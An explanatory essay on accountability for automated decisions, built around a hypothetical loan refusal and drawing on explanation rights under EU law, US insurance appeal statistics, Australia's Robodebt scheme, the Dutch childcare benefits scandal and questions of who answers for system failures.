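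Software should save all this automatically when the officer decides, because an officer who writes an explanation six months later is guessing about one file among thousands. If a language model took part, the record also needs the instructions it received and its full answer, because running the model again may produce a different answer. For AI agents, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a chain of records that runs from the source data to the effects of the action, with an entry for each handoff between agents.

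A lender takes on a privacy risk when it keeps payslips from people it refused. It can restrict who may open them and set a deletion date, which should fall after the deadline for complaints and lawsuits.

With a complete record, the ombudsman could find the error in Maria's case in minutes. The lender could then search for other applicants with weekly payslips who were refused by the same version of the system, which would help far more people than reopening her file alone.

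### From notice to correction

To challenge an automated decision, people need to know that software took part in it. They also need an explanation that shows them what to dispute, someone independent to hear the dispute, and a correction if they are right. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry into an Australian welfare scandal, recommended much of this for automated government decisions. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language descriptions of how each system works, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine.

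The person who hears the appeal should not be the officer who signed the refusal or someone who reports to that officer's manager. That person also needs the power to replace the decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an automated Australian government assessment in which a reviewer can only send the case back for the system to decide again. If Maria's appeal worked that way, the software could misread her payslip again.

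Correction should include more than a new decision. The lender would have to fix Maria's recorded income, offer her the loan on the original terms and correct any wrong information it had given a credit agency. If she lost work because she had no van, she might also have a claim for compensation.

### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency responsible, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna authority that had to enforce the ruling decided the company had already done enough.

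The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. It must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the rule by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

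For Maria, the lender could write: "Our software recorded your income as $800 a month. If it had recorded $2,400, with everything else unchanged, it would have recommended approval." She would see the mistake immediately. If the lender wrote only "You did not meet our affordability criteria", she would not know what to dispute.

An explanation like this can still mislead. The lender could mention Maria's income but leave out her postcode, which also lowered her score, and she would have no way to tell. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that the woman could check the explanation against them.

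The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach to secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law can't automatically rule out access when a trade secret is at stake. This division of work makes sense because most applicants want a sentence they can act on, while a regulator can compare that sentence with the decision record. But the process is slow, as the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court's order, and the case then had to go back to Austria.

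The right the court interpreted covers automated decisions, so a lender whose officers really review each file could argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on the output of a high-risk system.

### Why few appeals don't prove accuracy

The lender refuses 3,000 applications a month, and 250 of those refusals (8.3%) are wrong. If 4% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and all succeed, the lender corrects 10 errors and 240 remain. A manager who counted only successful appeals would conclude that 0.3% of refusals were wrong.

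People may not appeal a wrong loan decision because they don't know it was wrong, doubt that anyone will listen, or have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that the software has improved or that the lender has moved the appeal form to a page that is hard to find.

US health insurance shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and they often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

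Those rates imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that four-fifths of the unappealed denials were also mistakes. But if insurers would have reversed even a fifth of them on appeal, that would be about 730,000 denials, nearly twice as many as they did reverse.

These figures aren't an error rate for AI. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but its data don't show which denials involved it. A denial may also have been reversed only because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request.

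The newest figures are less informative than earlier ones. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. The 67% also covers fewer insurers than the 2024 figure and excludes urgent requests, so it doesn't show that reversals became rarer.

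Independent review may affect how insurers handle appeals. In the 2025 data, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general suggested this prompts insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The programmes differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation for their different reversal rates. The lender could copy the arrangement cheaply by automatically sending every rejected appeal to an outside underwriter.

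### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system, without machine learning, to calculate and raise debts against welfare recipients. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described it as "a system of business rules" that followed fixed instructions until somebody changed them.

The main rule was income averaging. The system spread the income in a person's tax records evenly over the period, then compared it with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging his earnings over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the system would flag that amount as unreported income for each fortnight he was on benefits. Unless he could supply evidence that this was wrong, he would be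 treated as owing the government money.

The scheme began in 2015. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

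People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* dates the tribunal's first decisions questioning averaging to 2016. Shorten was a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, but the Royal Commission also criticised their response to the tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings against the scheme.

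The department neither changed the rule nor appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". By not appealing, the government also avoided publicity, because an appeal would have moved a case to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key ruling. Each successful appeal by a person with a debt therefore corrected only that debt, while the system went on producing thousands more.

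Another outside check failed because the organisation under investigation gave false answers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the Robodebt scheme (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Investigators need an agency's underlying records as well as its own account.

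Legal action finally stopped the scheme. In 2019 Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in court, and the government conceded that it couldn't lawfully establish the debt by averaging alone. It stopped that practice that November, more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 it agreed to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected.

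A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. SBS News reports that the Royal Commission later uncovered information that wasn't considered in that settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

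The officials responsible faced milder consequences. Twelve current and former public servants breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). The anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading another department's staff over a Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people. The commission concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove offences by either official, as quoted in Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing*.

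Robodebt's rule was simple enough that anyone with a calculator could have found the fault, and a tribunal did find it. A machine-learning system would be harder to challenge, because the applicant couldn't work through its rule by hand. But a better explanation would not have fixed Robodebt, because the government already had a clear account of the error and ignored it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report trends in tribunal decisions to senior managers every quarter and use them to set measurable improvement goals. The lender could do the same with its appeals, and name a manager who must decide after each successful appeal whether other applicants have the same problem.

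### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the government office that paid childcare benefit wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It paid the benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score claims for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff were not told why it had flagged a claim.

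The software selected people for checks, but decisions by staff caused most of the harm. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, officials often demanded back the entire benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Some of these practices began before the office had the model.

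Parents who went to court usually lost. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, and it later admitted it had held this position for too long. If the people hearing appeals share the original mistake, a low success rate can be as misleading as a low number of appeals.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for parents for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the wider problem from 2018. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The government then promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. It eventually recognised more than 40,000 victims and was still processing their compensation in 2025.

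The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Shorten (2021) contrasted this with Australia, where no minister had lost a job over Robodebt. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election, and prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for its use of nationality. Fines like this one and the far larger one against Uber don't compensate the people harmed.

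### Who should answer for a wrong decision

When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

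A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak supervision of drivers. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, which had put one person in charge of watching a car that rarely needed help.

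The opposite risk is that nobody is held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that so many people are involved in computer systems that responsibility for a failure can be lost among them. Robodebt came close to this. After the anti-corruption commission cleared former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been a minister when the scheme was set up, he said that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That is reasonable as a general rule, but a department can reply that it was carrying out the minister's policy. If a named person has to answer for the system, the minister and the department can't each pass responsibility to the other.

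Elish's argument is a reason to choose that person carefully. The lender should name a senior manager who can change the workload, delay a software update or switch the system off. UK regulators already require banks to assign particular responsibilities to named senior managers.

Maria's refusal could have had several causes, and a different party would be responsible for each.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What they should do |
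|---|---|---|
| The software treated weekly pay as monthly | The supplier | Fix it, warn other customers and reimburse the lender |
| Nobody tested weekly payslips, or officers had twenty seconds and no payslip on screen | The lender's managers | Find the other applicants affected and change the working conditions |
| The officer had the payslip, six minutes and real authority, but confirmed without looking | The officer | Explain the decision, and accept retraining or discipline if it happens repeatedly |

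More than one row may apply. Maria shouldn't have to work out which, because she dealt only with the lender and can't see its contract with the supplier. The lender should correct the decision and compensate her first, then recover what it can from the supplier. The GDPR takes this approach to compensation for unlawful data processing. If several organisations share responsibility for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that organisation can then claim the others' shares from them.

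The lender should check the contract before buying the software, since a supplier may try to exclude liability for wrong recommendations or refuse to release logs. The lender also needs to let officers see the records of their own decisions. Otherwise, managers could blame an officer for refusing Maria's application, and the officer could not prove that her payslip never appeared on the screen.
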